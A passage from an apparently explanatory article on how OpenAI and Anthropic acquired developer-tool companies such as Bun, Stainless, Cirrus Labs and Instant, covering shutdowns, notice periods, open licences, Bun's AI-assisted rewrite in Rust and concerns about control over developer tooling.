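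On 21 October, ten weeks after the deal closed, Ona's site still had links for signing in and contacting sales, so the service was probably still running. Neither company has announced an end date. Ona's large customers, which included a major European drug company and the oldest bank in the United States, may have helped keep it open. Such customers often have long contracts and are valuable to a company trying to sell Codex to businesses.

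### Bun's promises and its record

Bun is a runtime, a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, outside a browser. It is newer and faster than Node.js, the usual choice, and also installs packages and runs tests. Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a single file with Bun inside. Bun told users, "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks," when it announced its sale to Anthropic.

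Bun promised that it would stay open source, that the same team would keep working on it in public and that it would be "extremely actively maintained". It also said, "Bun will ship faster." Anthropic also promised that Bun would stay open source.

Five months later, Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's AI to translate the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun's Zig code kept producing memory errors, many of which Rust can catch before a program runs. According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, about 64 copies of the AI worked in parallel for 11 days and wrote more than a million lines. The translation cost about $165,000. Sumner estimated that a human team would have needed a year.

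Users had little warning. On 5 May, Sumner told worried developers that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", according to heise's *AI Porting*. The team merged the code into Bun's main version on 14 May.

Bun then shipped more slowly. It published version 1.3.14 on 12 May and no stable release for the next 100 days. According to *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026), the longest recent gap had been six weeks, in late 2022. Sumner announced a release for 7 July but missed that date and several later ones. In his complaint *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a developer who had moved all his work to Bun, counted 15,800 commits in a month from Bun's main bot and 790 from Sumner.

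Anthropic's ownership can't fairly be blamed for all of this, because a Claude Code bot already had more merged pull requests than any other account in Bun's repository before the sale. But the bot's proposals were arriving faster than the team could handle them. By Lockwood's count, it had 1,277 open pull requests on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July.

The new version came out on 20 August. According to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), it fixed more than 2,900 issues, used up to 35% less memory and passed 1,517 more of Node.js's own tests. Version 1.4.3, released by 10 October, fixed another 166 issues and added a tool for checking code (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*). Anthropic has therefore kept its promises about openness and active development, but for one summer it did not deliver the faster releases it had promised, and users who wanted stability got a different program under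 the same name.

### What an open licence guarantees

Bun is open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software as long as copies include the copyright notice and licence text. A new owner cannot in practice take these rights back for versions already released.

Bun's licence does not require Anthropic to fix bugs, publish new versions or listen to users. Anthropic could release a later version under stricter terms. The licence also disclaims any warranty, so a user whose online shop goes offline because of a fault in Bun generally has no claim under the licence.

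A company that runs its online shop on Bun 1.3.14 and distrusts the Rust version can keep using the old version for as long as it likes. It can also start a fork, a separate project based on the old code, and invite others to join. But if somebody finds a security hole next year, Anthropic's fix will be in Rust and will not fit the old Zig code. The company would have to write its own fix for software that had a team of 14 before the sale. Moving to Node.js might well be cheaper, since Bun imitates it closely.

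An open licence also does not keep a hosted service running. Instant, an open-source database for apps, stopped taking new users when its team joined OpenAI in August 2026, and said its cloud service would close on 31 August 2027. It published instructions for running the software on other machines. Developers who follow them can keep their apps, but must pay for servers, make backups and fix faults themselves. Conductor's cloud users had no such option under the original closing plan.

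Promises to users of open tools also vary in strength. When OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Astral, which makes popular free tools for Python, OpenAI (2026) said it "plans to support" them after the deal closed. That is a weaker commitment than Bun's users received, though the licences on the existing versions protect both groups in the same way.

### The services that OpenAI and Anthropic closed

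Instant gave about a year's notice and promised to keep backups for another year. Cirrus Labs and Stainless moved faster.

Cirrus Labs ran Cirrus CI, which automatically tested developers' code whenever they submitted a change. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it was joining OpenAI (Cabana, 2026, *Cirrus Labs is joining OpenAI*). Cirrus Labs (2026) said Cirrus CI would shut down on 1 June, 55 days after the announcement. It promised to keep running Cirrus Runners, a related service, for existing customers until their contracts ended, and to put its other tools under a more permissive licence.

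At least one customer thought the company had broken the promise about Runners. On 22 April, maflcko moved the tests for Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, to another provider and wrote that OpenAI had "promptly shut it down" (*ci*, 2026). The evidence was that the service's web address no longer led anywhere, but a temporary fault could also cause that.

Stainless made software development kits (SDKs), which let programmers use a company's online service without writing all the connecting code. A payment company could give Stainless a description of its service and get back kits for Python, Java and other languages. Anthropic announced its purchase of Stainless on 18 May. The same day, Rattray (2026) told customers in *Stainless is joining Anthropic* that the hosted products would close and that "new signups, projects, and SDKs will not be available". Customers could keep and modify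 the kits they had already generated, but would need another way to update them when their own services changed.

| Question | Cirrus Labs | Stainless | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Undisclosed | Reportedly more than $300 million | Undisclosed |
| Where the team went | OpenAI's Agent Infrastructure team | Anthropic's Claude Platform team | OpenAI |
| What happened to the product | Closing date for Cirrus CI; Runners limited to existing contracts | Wind-down of all hosted products | Closing date for the cloud service; code stays open source |
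| Notice to users | 55 days for Cirrus CI | None for new projects; no closing date in the announcement | About 12 months |
| How matters stand now | Cirrus CI past its closing date of 1 June 2026 | Closed to new projects since 18 May 2026 | Cloud service due to run until 31 August 2027 |

Conductor gave cloud users 16 days before closure, less than the year Instant gave or the 55 days Cirrus Labs gave. But unlike Stainless, Conductor let existing customers create new work for the first nine days.

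The same five facts for the three products that stayed open are:

| Question | Pierre | Ona | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Where the team went | Due to join OpenAI | OpenAI's Codex team | Anthropic, where it still works on Bun |
| What happened to the product | Code Storage stays open while its features move into Codex | Probably still available in October 2026 | Still open source, but rewritten in Rust |
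| Notice to users | No closure announced | No closure announced | No closure |
| How matters stand now | Independent until the deal closes | Owned by OpenAI since 10 August 2026 | Owned by Anthropic and still getting releases |

### Control over where developers work

Critics of these purchases can point to Stainless, which many technology companies, including other AI laboratories, relied on. Data Phoenix's *Anthropic acquires SDK tooling startup Stainless for over $300M* argued that the deal would make the service unavailable to Anthropic's competitors. Stainless had also generated all of Anthropic's official SDKs, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic could therefore keep the people who built the tool while its rivals had to replace it. It cannot force rivals to replace Bun, because Bun's licence lets everyone keep using the code.

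OpenAI's purchases of Ona and Pierre could give it a different kind of control by making Codex harder to leave. A team might eventually store its code, run its agents and review their changes in Codex. Developers can now try Claude Code by opening another program, but a team that had put everything in Codex would also have to move its repositories, access rules and machine settings. Deutscher reported that observers saw the Pierre deal as a challenge to Microsoft's GitHub.

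OpenAI also had a practical reason to want its own system for storing code. Palazzolo and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Is Developing an Internal Alternative to Microsoft’s GitHub* that the project began after GitHub outages had repeatedly stopped OpenAI's engineers from working. Two days before the Pierre deal, OpenAI described Pando, the system it had built to store code for its own engineers and agents. This does not rule out a plan to draw developers away from GitHub, because OpenAI could later sell a system it first built for itself.

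The case for control is weaker for Bun. Competing coding agents such as OpenCode also use Bun, and Anthropic cannot stop them. Anthropic can decide whose bugs the team fixes first, but it did not need to own Bun to have that influence, since Bun had been prioritizing the Claude Code team's requests for months before the sale.

The sellers say an AI laboratory can give a small company money, customers and models it could not get alone. Bun had raised $26 million but had no revenue. Sumner argued that investors would eventually want a return, and that under Anthropic the team could improve the software without first working out how to make money from it. Ona said OpenAI offered research and distribution on a scale it "could never reach alone".

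Kelley (2026), who created Zig, argued in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Bun did not need investors because Sumner could have made a good living from crowdfunding. Kelley had an interest in the matter, since Bun had just abandoned Zig. A good living for one person would also not pay 14 salaries. Still, Cirrus Labs lasted nine years without outside investment.

None of these companies described itself as close to failure. Bun had enough money for four more years, and Ona said weekly use of its agents had grown thirteenfold since the start of 2026. The Rust rewrite would have cost an independent Bun less than 1% of the money it had raised. Getting the model would have been much harder, because Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released.
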